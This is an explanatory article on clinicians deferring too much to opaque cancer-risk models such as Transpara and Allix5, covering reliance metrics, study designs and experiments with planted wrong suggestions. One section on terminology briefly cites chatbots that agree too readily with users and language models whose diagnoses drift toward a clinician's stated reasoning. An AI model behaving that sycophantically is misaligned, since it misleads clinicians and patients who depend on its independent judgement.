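# Over-alignment with opaque cancer-risk models: measuring it and testing explanations and human oversight as remedies

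## Opaque cancer-risk models and the problem of following them too closely

A cancer-risk model is a computer program that estimates whether a patient has a tumour now or will develop one later. It takes in material that a clinician would often look at anyway, such as a mammogram, a photograph of a mole or a set of test results. Its output is short, such as a percentage, a category or a box drawn on an image. Some of the best evidence that these models help comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists in the standard way. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it.

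The problem arises when a model is wrong and the clinician follows it. Many of these models cannot show the reasons for their results, so these cases are hard to identify.

### What goes in and what comes out

Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, is designed to detect existing cancers. The FDA (2024), which regulates medical devices in the US, cleared version 2.1.0 for physicians who read screening mammograms. The software marks suspicious regions, scores each from 1 to 100, and gives the whole exam either a score from 1 to 10 or a label of low, intermediate or elevated risk. A detection tool can also suggest a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to grade breast findings, where 1 is a negative exam and 5 is highly suggestive of cancer. Allix5, made by Clairity, instead uses four standard mammogram views to estimate the risk of developing breast cancer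 over the next five years, as a percentage.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers a detection tool flags, and specificity is the share of cancer-free cases it clears. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so the tool catches more cancers but also flags more women who don't have cancer. ScreenPoint tested Transpara on 10,207 exams, 1,350 of them with biopsy-proven cancer. On two-dimensional mammograms, the software flagged 97.4% of cancers at 70% specificity, 95.2% at 80% specificity, and 80.8% at 97% specificity, the setting used for the "elevated" label.

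Those figures are good, but most flags would still be false. Among 10,000 women of whom 60 have cancer, roughly the rate in MASAI, the software at its strict setting would label about 48 women with cancer and about 298 healthy women "elevated". A woman with that label would therefore have a 14% chance of having cancer.

The score ranks exams and does not directly give the probability of cancer, so a 10 out of 10 can sound like near-certainty when the probability is low. The manufacturer of Transpara set the scale of an earlier version so that about a tenth of cancer-free mammograms would fall into each of the ten categories, according to the FDA text in Innolitics's database of medical devices. About 994 healthy women among the same 10,000 would therefore score 10. Even if all 60 cancers also scored 10, a woman with that score would have less than a 6% chance of cancer.

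A calibrated probability is a stronger claim because it must match how often the predicted event occurs. Of the women who receive a figure of 3%, about three in a hundred should go on to have cancer. According to the Innolitics copy, Clairity's percentage is the expected proportion of women with similar mammogram features who will have or develop a new breast cancer within five years. A model can be calibrated overall but not in a subgroup. The Innolitics summary notes that Clairity's tests did not demonstrate that Allix5 works in women with breast implants.

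A clinician cannot tell whether a risk model is well calibrated by seeing patients one at a time. Sánchez gives the example of a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals were using before independent researchers had evaluated it. When they did, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose users cannot see how its inputs led to its output. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, uses Jenna Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity: a company or state keeps the workings secret, the user lacks the training to follow them, or the model is too complex to follow. A commercial neural network that reads mammograms can easily have all three. The box it draws on the image shows where it found something, but not why it scored that patch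 78 and the one beside it 12.

### Too closely, compared with what?

Over-alignment with such a model means moving one's judgement towards its output further than the model's reliability and one's own evidence warrant. That needs a standard for "warrant", and the usual one is Bayes' rule. In its odds form:

odds of cancer after the output = odds before × (how often this output occurs with cancer ÷ how often it occurs without)

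Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 40%, mainly because of a change the woman noticed, which is not among the software's inputs. The software does not label the exam "elevated". At Transpara's strict setting, this happens with 19.2% of cancers and 97% of cancer-free exams, so the odds fall about fivefold and the chance drops to about 12%. A radiologist who settles on 12% has used the software properly. One who stays at 40% has ignored useful evidence, and one who goes down to 1% and sends the woman home has over-aligned, even if she turns out to be healthy.

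The sum assumes that the radiologist's evidence and the software's are independent, but often they are not, because both come from the same image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a model's probabilities. The radiologists treated the model's probabilities as independent of their own reading, in effect counting the same evidence twice.

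Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that when users haven't been told how often an output is right, there is no single Bayesian answer to how far they should follow it without further assumptions about what they believe about the source. They asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. Participants changed their judgments most when the recommendation contradicted a confident first guess. This gives some reason to doubt that confident clinicians would resist a wrong output, though the participants were lay people judging faces, and a large shift is not necessarily excessive.

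Most clinical research concerns a narrower problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion over contrary evidence and shows up as errors. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which separates omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction. A radiologist makes a commission error if she is about to grade a jagged mass BI-RADS 4, sees a suggested 2 and files a 2. Over-alignment also includes relying too heavily on the model when it happens to be right. Agarwal and colleagues, however, use "automation bias" for the overweighting itself, whether or not an error follows.

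Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, even without trusting its source. A dermatologist who would have put a mole's cancer risk at 40% unaided might settle on 15% after first seeing the software's "8%", even with a low opinion of the software. Anchoring therefore depends a good deal on whether clinicians see the score before making their own judgment, and the two breast tools differ on this. Transpara's users may consult it before, during or after their own reading, whereas under the FDA's order for Allix5, the radiologist is expected to finish reading first.

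Complacency is a failure of attention. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) finds broad agreement that it involves a person monitoring an automated system, checking it less often than they should, and performing worse as a result. For example, a second reader at the end of a long list might glance for two seconds at each exam labelled "low". Researchers disagree on whether that reader is complacent on a day when every label is correct. Some infer complacency only from a missed error. Others find this circular and compare the person's rate of checking with an optimal rate. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both.

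Deferring to the model is sometimes correct. In the chest X-ray experiment, the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A trainee who judges lung nodules less accurately than the model, and has nothing to add from the patient's history, does best to follow it, even though it will sometimes be wrong. One mistake made this way does not show that the trainee is over-aligned.

The opposite fault is under-reliance, giving a model's output less weight than it deserves. For example, a radiologist might dismiss a correct mark on a small cluster of calcifications because the last dozen marks were false. Hildt describes a trial in Copenhagen in which a black-box model analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The model was more sensitive and faster than the dispatchers, but its alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests they recognised.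 Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that their radiologists moved towards the model but, on the best-fitting account, not far enough, and that its predictions did not improve diagnostic quality on average. A shift towards the model is therefore not by itself evidence of over-alignment.

Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of that study, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much and sometimes discount valid findings. A remedy that only makes clinicians more suspicious could therefore replace the first error with the second. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and keeping one's own judgement when the advice is wrong.

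### Other uses of the word

"Over-alignment" is not an established name for this behaviour, and a literature search for it finds other uses of the term. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use it for health chatbots that are too cautious, which they argue can harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Fitzgerald, in *Introducing Over-Alignment*, uses it for chatbots that agree too readily with their users, which is more commonly called sycophancy. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports a clinical version of this, in which language models' diagnoses moved towards those of the clinician whose reasoning they had received.

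*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) measures clinicians' "alignment with AI advice", which is the closest use of the term to the one that matters for tumour models. When the software listed poor treatment plans as options to consider, clinicians chose one of them 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for unaided clinicians. Readers can find studies of cancer diagnosis by searching for "automation bias" and "over-reliance".

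### Why a good opaque model is hard to check

The argument that accuracy and opacity together breed over-alignment has four premises, and each can fail separately.

People may follow a cancer-risk model too closely because they come to trust a model that is usually right, and people who trust a tool check it less. To show this for cancer, researchers would have to vary a model's accuracy between groups of readers and record how carefully each group looked. Evidence from other fields leans this way. Merritt and colleagues report that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when the system gives no explanation of its behaviour. But in one of the experiments they review, reliability made a difference only when operators had several tasks at once. Readers in a busy clinic probably do, but those in a quiet reading study may not, so such a study could underestimate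 the problem.

The second premise is that the errors are rare. Among the 10,000 women at Transpara's strict setting, about one in every 840 exams without an "elevated" label would contain a missed cancer, so a reader could go through several long sessions without seeing one. But the errors are common as a share of cancers, because the software misses about one in five at that setting. Test-set figures cannot establish how common the errors are at a given hospital, which has to follow up its own patients, including those the model cleared. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the worst version of the problem, in which a usually reliable model is given a kind of case absent from its training data and confidently returns a low malignancy risk.

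The next premise is opacity, meaning that the output gives few signs of which cases the model got wrong. Proving this would require showing that clinicians cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, and that they do better when they can see the reasons. This premise is the most open to objection, because a model can be opaque while its output is easy to check. Sánchez notes that a clinician can easily verify a marked region by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnostic conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. A probability also gives some warning of error. In the chest X-ray experiment, assistance helped when the model was highly confident and did harm when it was uncertain. The premise is strongest for an absent mark, which gives the reader nowhere to look, and for a five-year risk, which nobody can verify when the prediction is made.

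If all that holds, the person whose job is to catch errors has little practice at it and little information to judge by. Feedback is also slow, since a missed cancer may surface only months or years later. Showing this would require testing the same clinicians repeatedly, with errors planted at realistic rates. The nearest evidence is from colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that in four Polish centres, endoscopists working without AI found precancerous growths called adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomised and covered three months before and three months after the introduction. It also measured unaided detection, which is a different skill from spotting a machine's mistake. More practice may not solve the problem, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome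 complacency in novices or experts.

This argument does not imply that patients are better off without the models. In MASAI, cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more frequent with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). Screening can improve overall while the remaining errors become harder for people to catch.

### Clinician, second reader and patient

The treating clinician usually knows the patient's history, examination findings and earlier results, which the model lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists the clinical history improved their diagnoses, while giving them the model's predictions did not. But a family doctor or surgeon may receive only a score in a report and not be trained to read the image it was based on.

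A second reader or reviewer is there to disagree when necessary. In the Swedish programme, two radiologists read each mammogram as standard, and the value of the second reading depends on the radiologists judging separately. If both see the same score first, both may make the same mistake, and their agreement will seem to confirm it.

Patients increasingly use these outputs directly. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston has begun to give Clairity risk scores, which women can request at a screening appointment, according to AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC*. Some patients also take their questions to a chatbot. Guo and colleagues cite a survey in which about 30% of US consumers used generative AI for health needs between doctor's appointments. Patients can compare a score with their symptoms and family history, but they can't read the mammogram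 themselves, so they depend on someone else to explain how often the score is wrong.

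## How to measure whether clinicians defer too much

To tell whether a clinician defers too much, a researcher needs four facts about each case: the clinician's unaided judgement, the model's output, the clinician's final judgement, and whether the patient had cancer. The last comes from a biopsy or, for patients who never had one, from follow-up. Without the unaided judgement, the researcher can't tell whether a radiologist who gave the same wrong answer as the model abandoned a correct one or was wrong from the start.

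In a hypothetical example, readers judge whether each of 1,000 skin lesions is cancerous, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer. They never change an answer that matches the model's.

| Reader's first judgement | Model's answer | Lesions | Reader right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 750 | 750 |
| Wrong | Right | 150 | 120 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 0 |
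| **Total** | | **1,000** | **890** |

The readers alone are right on 800 of 1,000 lesions, and the model alone is right on 900. The model's advice raises the readers' accuracy from 80% to 89% overall, but lowers it from 50% to 20% on the 100 lesions the model gets wrong.

### Why agreement and average accuracy mislead

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the model's. A high agreement fraction doesn't by itself show that readers defer too much. In the example it is 95%, but the readers agreed with the model on 800 of the 1,000 lesions before they saw its answers, and a reader who was always right would agree with it on 900. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the reader changes to the model's answer. In the example, readers switched in 150 of 200 disagreements, or 75%, and 120 of those switches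 were improvements.

Counting agreement only where the model is wrong is better, but it still overstates how much clinicians defer. The readers finish with the model's wrong answer on 80 of 100 lesions, but they had made the same mistake unaided on 50 of those 80. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about ten used an approach that would count all 80 as over-reliance.

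The difference can be large in practice. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without a model, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. The model's answer was wrong in 120 of the aided readings, and the pathologists' diagnosis matched it in 93 of those, or 77.5%. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it, because the same pathologist had also been wrong without the model in 81 of them and had gone from right to wrong in only 12.

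Average accuracy has the opposite fault, because a large gain on the model's right answers can hide a loss on its wrong ones. It also depends on how often the model is right. In the lesion example, advice adds about 13 right answers for every 100 lesions the model gets right and removes 30 for every 100 it gets wrong. If the model's accuracy fell below about 69% at another hospital and readers responded to its advice in the same way, they would be less accurate with advice than without it. Accuracy was still the most common measure in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, reported by 16 of the 22.

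### Formulas that use the first judgement

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that count only the cases where the person and the model first disagree. They call the first relative AI reliance:

wrong first judgements corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first judgements that met right advice

The second is relative self-reliance:

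right first judgements kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first judgements that met wrong advice

The readers of the 1,000 lesions score 120 ÷ 150, or 80%, on the first measure and 20 ÷ 50, or 40%, on the second. Researchers need to report both, because a reader who always copies the model scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while one who never looks at it scores the reverse.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases of initial agreement because the answers don't show whether the person relied on the model or on their own judgment. That is reasonable, but it removes 800 of the 1,000 lesions, including the 50 that both the dermatologist and the model got wrong. If the dermatologist was unsure about one of those 50, the model's agreement might have persuaded her not to ask for a second opinion. Neither measure would detect this, but a researcher who also recorded confidence before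 and after the advice could at least see whether she became more confident.

The automation-bias rate usually has the same numerator everywhere, the number of right judgements that people abandoned for wrong advice. The denominator varies, and it changes the result enormously:

| Denominator | 1,000 lesions | Lung pathology trial |
|---|---|---|
| All aided readings | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) |
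| Readings with a wrong output | 30 of 100 (30%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
| Readings with a wrong output and a right first judgement | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of at most 39 (at least 31%) |

The first denominator suits a hospital manager who wants to know how many patients the problem affects. It is a poor measure of how readers behave, because a more accurate model lowers the rate even if they copy every mistake. The last denominator gives a rate that does describe the readers, and this rate equals 100% minus relative self-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used the first denominator to report a rate of 7% among pathologists, and noted that this fell within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review had found in other medical specialties. Such a comparison means little unless the models were wrong about equally often.

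### Weight of advice

Percentages need a different measure, because a clinician can move part of the way towards a model. The usual one is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a dermatologist first puts a mole's cancer risk at 40%, sees the model's estimate of 8% and settles on 15%, the weight she gave the model's advice is (40 − 15) ÷ (40 − 8), or 0.78. A weight of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and 1 means she adopted the model's. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk in which the average weight was about 0.54.

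The formula breaks down when the first estimate equals the model's, since that means dividing by zero. When the two are merely close, a trivial change of mind gives a wild value. Values can also fall below 0, if the clinician moves away from the advice, or above 1, if she overshoots it. Researchers often clip these to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide how strongly some people reacted. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always stays in that range:

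|final − first| ÷ (|final − model's| + |final − first|)

This loses the direction of the change. A dermatologist who moves away from the model's 40%, to 72%, scores 0.33, the same as one who moves a third of the way towards the model. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also fitted a regression that predicts the final estimate from the first estimate and the model's. This avoids the division, but the reader's and model's estimates tend to rise and fall together when both are based on the same image, which makes their influences hard to separate.

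Whether a reader gives a model too much weight depends on how accurate each of them is. If their estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight on the model is the variance of the reader's errors divided by the sum of both variances. This is 0.5 if the two are equally accurate and 0.8 if the reader's typical error is twice the model's. In the second case, a pathologist who gives the model a weight of 0.6 when estimating the share of tumour cells on a slide is relying on it too little.

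### Were the readers wrong to defer?

Readers who always followed the model would have been right on 900 of the 1,000 lesions, ten more than they managed by using their judgement. When they disagreed with the model, it was right three times out of four. A reader who could not tell the good advice from the bad should therefore have followed all of it, even though that meant abandoning all 50 of the right judgements instead of 30.

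*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two standards for judging reliance. By the outcome-graded standard, reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice that turns out to be right and rejects advice that turns out to be wrong. By the strategy-graded standard, it is appropriate if the person accepts advice whenever the model can be expected to do better than they would. By the outcome standard, the readers over-relied on 80 lesions, including the 50 they had also got wrong alone, and under-relied on 30. By the strategy standard, judged on accuracy alone, they deferred too little. Fok and Weld prefer the strategy standard because the outcome standard counts a sensible decision as a mistake if it happens to turn out badly.

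So a fall from 50% to 20% on the model's mistakes shows that wrong outputs mislead people, but it does not establish over-alignment, which is a stronger claim. The lung pathology trial is an even clearer case, because the model's displayed answer was right in 97.7% of readings, while the pathologists using it were right in 91.7%. The 30 correct judgements that the readers abandoned should still be counted separately because, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, it makes an ethical difference whether a model led someone into a mistake or they would have made it anyway.

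The comparison so far counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which hardly anyone believes. Suppose the model misses more cancers than the readers do but raises far fewer false alarms. Of the 120 errors that readers correct, 20 are missed cancers and 100 are false alarms. Of the 30 right judgements they abandon, 25 are cancers they had spotted and 5 are benign lesions they had cleared. Of the 30 errors they fail to correct, 5 are missed cancers and 25 are false alarms. Of the 20 right judgements they keep, 15 are cancers and 5 are benign lesions. The next table compares four ways of using the model, with a missed cancer counting as much as ten false alarms.

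| Policy | Right | Change in missed cancers | Change in false alarms | Change in harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readers with advice | 890 | +5 | −95 | −45 |
| Always follow the model | 900 | +15 | −115 | +35 |
| Call it cancer if either does | 815 | −25 | +10 | −240 |

When missed cancers are given this much more weight, the most accurate policy is worse than having no model. The best policy is to let the model add suspicions but never remove them, even though that policy is right on only 815 lesions. Under it, readers would side with the model in 35 of the 200 disagreements. They sided with it in 150, which was too few for the best accuracy but far too many under this weighting. A study that sets out to show over-alignment should therefore set the relative weight of the two errors before it collects any data. If a missed cancer counts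 more than 19 times as much as a false alarm, the readers in this example would do better without the advice.

### The best use of both sources

The policies in the table use only the two answers, but a reader also has the image and a sense of how sure she is. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares real people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The ideal decision-maker knows how likely each source is to be right given that information, and picks the answer with the better expected score. This gives "warrant" a precise meaning in the definition of over-alignment.

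The baseline in their framework is the score from always using the better source, which for the lesions is 900 if all errors count equally. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score, which can't exceed 950 here because the framework only allows a choice between the two answers, and both are wrong on 50 lesions. Reaching 950 would mean spotting every model mistake that the readers had avoided, and the images may not contain enough information for that.

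Suppose the readers also rated their confidence. In the 200 disagreements, they were confident about 60 lesions and right on 40 of them, and unsure about 140 and right on only 10. An ideal decision-maker would keep the confident judgements and follow the model on the rest, which gives 920 right answers in total. She would side with the model in 70% of disagreements, whereas the readers did so in 75%, so by this standard they over-relied slightly. If their confidence had carried no information, the ideal decision-maker would have sided with the model in every disagreement, and the readers' 75% would have counted as under-reliance.

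The framework then splits the 30-lesion gap between the readers' 890 correct decisions and the ideal 920 into two losses. An ideal decision-maker forced to follow the model in 75% of disagreements would get about 917 right, so about three of the 30 come from following the model too often, which Guo, Wu and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 27 come from following it on the wrong lesions, which they call discrimination loss. Telling these readers to trust the model less would therefore gain almost nothing, and they instead need help recognising which outputs are wrong.

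Guo, Wu and colleagues found this pattern in a real experiment where online participants answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations didn't help because participants over-relied on the AI. Participants did over-rely, but this lowered their performance much less than accepting advice on the wrong questions did.

The benchmark is hard to estimate for medical images because each image is different, and nobody can observe how often the model is right on identical cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit assumes that the right choice on every case can be known, which would give 950 for the lesions. The lower limit groups similar cases, as the confidence ratings did, and gives 920. The ideal decision-maker also knows how reliable the model is, but many clinicians have never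 learned this, so they may fall short of the benchmark because of missing information as well as poor judgement.

### What different study designs can identify

In the simplest study, readers see each case and the model's output together and give one answer. In the lesion example, researchers would find that readers were right on 97% of the cases the model got right and 20% of those it got wrong. They could not tell how much of that gap the advice had caused, because cases a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. Readers working alone were right on 83% of the lesions the model got right and only 50% of those it got wrong.

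Randomly assigning some readers to work without the model solves that problem. The researchers can then see that advice lowers accuracy from 50% to 20% on the cases the model gets wrong, but they still can't see who changed their mind. Of every 100 answers, readers might have abandoned 30 right ones, or abandoned 40 right ones and corrected 10 wrong ones, so the researchers can't calculate either of the measures from Schemmer and colleagues.

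Both measures can be calculated if each reader commits to an answer before seeing the output, as in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. But committing first may change how people behave. A reader who has studied a lesion and written down "cancer" has more reason to resist a contrary output than someone who saw the output first. The design also can't detect a reader who looks less carefully because the model has already cleared the case. It is better suited to tools like Allix5, whose users are expected to finish reading before they see the output, than to tools like Transpara, whose users may open it at any point. A study of a tool like Transpara should include a group that sees the output from the start.

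In a crossover study, each reader judges the same cases with and without the model, usually some weeks apart. This design keeps the unaided reading separate and compares each reader with themselves, but a reader's judgment can also change between sessions for no particular reason. In the lung pathology trial, 32 readings were right without the model and wrong with it, and only 12 of those involved adopting a wrong output. Having some readers judge the cases twice without the model would show how much inconsistency to expect.

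Readers may also remember cases from the first session. Guo, Zhang and colleagues left four weeks between sessions, randomised which condition came first, and repeated the analysis on the first session alone. The odds ratio for a correct diagnosis with the model was 2.48 in that session and 2.31 overall, so memory probably explains little of the average benefit. But the first-session analysis compares different groups of pathologists, so it can't confirm the 12 individual changes.

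Cases where the model is wrong are the most informative, but a good model produces few of them. If one output in 50 is wrong and readers would have been right on half of those cases without the model, it takes 5,000 readings to collect 50 useful ones. With 50, a self-reliance score of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and more if a few readers supply most of the data. Researchers therefore often plant errors. They can also separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case by randomly showing some readers a right output and others a wrong one for the same lesion.

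A study that plants many errors in a model's advice tests a less accurate model than the one in the clinic. Clinicians who notice the extra errors will probably trust the model less than they would trust the real one, so the study would underestimate deference. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate at judging whether hotel reviews were fake, but chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. They gave participants no feedback during the main task, which limited how much people could learn about the error rate. Invented errors can also be cruder than real ones. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this by using the mistakes that a working model made on its own.

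### Repeated use

A study lasting one afternoon can't show what happens after a year. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the tool. They define four effects that a trial could estimate at any given point. Suppose that radiologists are reading their 500th case and that the outcome is their accuracy when the model is wrong:

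| Experience with the model | Accuracy on its mistakes |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 50% |
| Has it for the first time now | 35% |
| Has had it for every case | 20% |
| Had it for every case until now | 45% |

The immediate effect is the second row minus the first, or −15 points. The habituation effect is the third row minus the second, also −15. They add up to the global effect of −30, which is what a hospital would see if it used the model for everything. The skilling effect is the last row minus the first, or −5, which means the radiologists have become slightly worse at working alone. To calculate the skilling effect, the researchers must keep recording the model's output even when they hide it from the radiologist.

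Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four. It randomly assigns some clinicians to have the model throughout and others never to have it, while the rest either start or stop using it at staggered times. A simpler trial that assigns clinicians to always or never have the model estimates the global effect more efficiently, but can't separate the immediate effect from habituation.

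Many trials instead randomise each patient, so that the same clinician sees the model's output for some patients and not for others. If clinicians grow more deferential with use, such a trial shows them at only partial exposure. Wang and Baiocchi work this out for a simple case in which growing familiarity makes clinicians more likely to agree with the model whether it is right or wrong. In a long trial, the estimated effect on accuracy differs from the true global effect by

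−(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b

where p is the share of patients for whom the clinician sees the output, a is the model's accuracy, and b is how much full exposure raises the chance of agreement. With half the patients assisted, a model that is 90% accurate and a rise of 20 points, the trial underestimates the benefit by 8 points. The same assumptions imply that it underestimates how often clinicians follow wrong outputs by 10 points, so full use would bring both more right answers and more copied mistakes.

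In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, the double wedge needed at least about 175 clinicians to estimate the average global effect more accurately than randomising patients did when the bias rose by 20 points, and about 833 when it rose by 10. Few reading studies have that many. A smaller study could follow two groups of clinicians for several months, one with the model and one without, and give both the same planted errors at the start and the end.

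The group without the model also helps detect deference that first-judgement measures can miss. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, an online experiment on diagnosing colds, influenza and dengue fever, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) noticed that repeated advice could influence the judgements people made before they saw the next piece of advice. A radiologist influenced in this way may make the model's mistakes before seeing its advice, and a study that compares only her first and final answers would then find no deference.

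## Testing clinicians with wrong cancer predictions

To find out what clinicians do with a wrong output, researchers show them some on purpose. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2023. As RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, each with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly:

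| Radiologists | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No radiologist read mammograms without a suggestion, so the first column doesn't show what they could do alone, though both accounts describe accuracy as falling from that column to the second. If the inexperienced group would have been right half the time unaided, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If they would have been right 75% of the time, wrong suggestions lowered it by 55. For any one radiologist, the two columns also cover different mammograms, which may not have been equally hard. The experiment shows that the suggestions had a large influence, but not how much of it was help and how much was harm.

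Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The radiologists read them first without AI, then with an AI's BI-RADS-like recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a heat map. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but believable.

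In half of the readings with an altered recommendation, the radiologists saw it before deciding, and they followed it in 65 of 180 (36.1%). In the other half, they graded the mammogram before seeing the recommendation, and they then abandoned a correct grade for the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Comparing these rates directly doesn't show how much grading first protects radiologists, because the 65 may include mistakes they would have made anyway, while the 61 includes only correct grades they abandoned. The 180 readings behind the second rate also include some where the first grade was already wrong, so radiologists gave up more than 34% of the correct grades they could have lost.

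All one-category changes count equally in the rates, but some matter much more than others. Moving a mammogram from BI-RADS 4 to 3 can replace a biopsy with a follow-up scan, while moving it from 2 to 1 changes nothing for the woman. Both rates fell by about half in the round with heat maps, but that round always came last, so the heat maps may not have caused the drop.

### When the software leaves a cancer unmarked

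In both of those experiments the radiologists saw a wrong answer, but a detection tool can also fail by showing nothing. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, judged them again with commercial software from Lunit, while a camera tracked their eyes. The software made the errors itself, but the researchers had chosen the cases to include many of them. It missed 14 of the 40 women with cancer and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 without.

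On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the software (about ten cancers) and 39% with it (five or six). This is stronger evidence of harm than the Dratsch figures because it compares the same readers on the same cases with and without the software.

The results for the 14 healthy women whom the software wrongly marked are harder to explain. Specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the software, although readers who followed its marks would have recalled more of these women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, a normal mammogram on which the software displayed three marks, two with a suspicion score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it when they worked alone, but only two did with the software, perhaps because the low scores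 reassured them.

Alternatively, readers may have recalled fewer women in the second round, whether or not they had cancer and whatever the software displayed. That would lower sensitivity on the missed cancers and raise specificity on the healthy women. The design can't rule this out because all the readers used the software in the second round.

The mix of cases probably matters too. Two-thirds of the women in the test had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at an ordinary screening session, and the readers working alone recalled about four in five of the 14 healthy women. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* also used a test set with a high share of cancers. Its radiologists caught many more cancers and raised many more false alarms than the original screening readers had, and AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by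 28%. So the 71% may be higher than the same readers would achieve in a clinic, where they have less reason to suspect cancer. The drop of 32 points would then overstate how many more cancers readers would miss in routine screening, although it still suggests that a blank image makes them less likely to find a tumour.

The eye-tracking was meant to show how this happens. When the software left a cancer unmarked, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. When it wrongly marked healthy women, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. In comments quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib interprets the first result as reduced search effort. But fixations fell by about 6% while sensitivity fell by almost half, so reduced effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some readers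 may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. Recording whether each reader's eyes rested on the tumour would distinguish these misses from those caused by incomplete search, which need a different remedy.

Taib also reports that gaze changed only when the software was wrong, but this doesn't mean that readers sensed its mistakes. An image on which the software missed a cancer can look just like one it correctly left blank, and the test contained only six correctly blank images, too few to reveal a small change. The readers also had little experience working with AI, so the study can't show whether a year of use would make them search less or teach them when to be careful.

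### Risk percentages and time pressure

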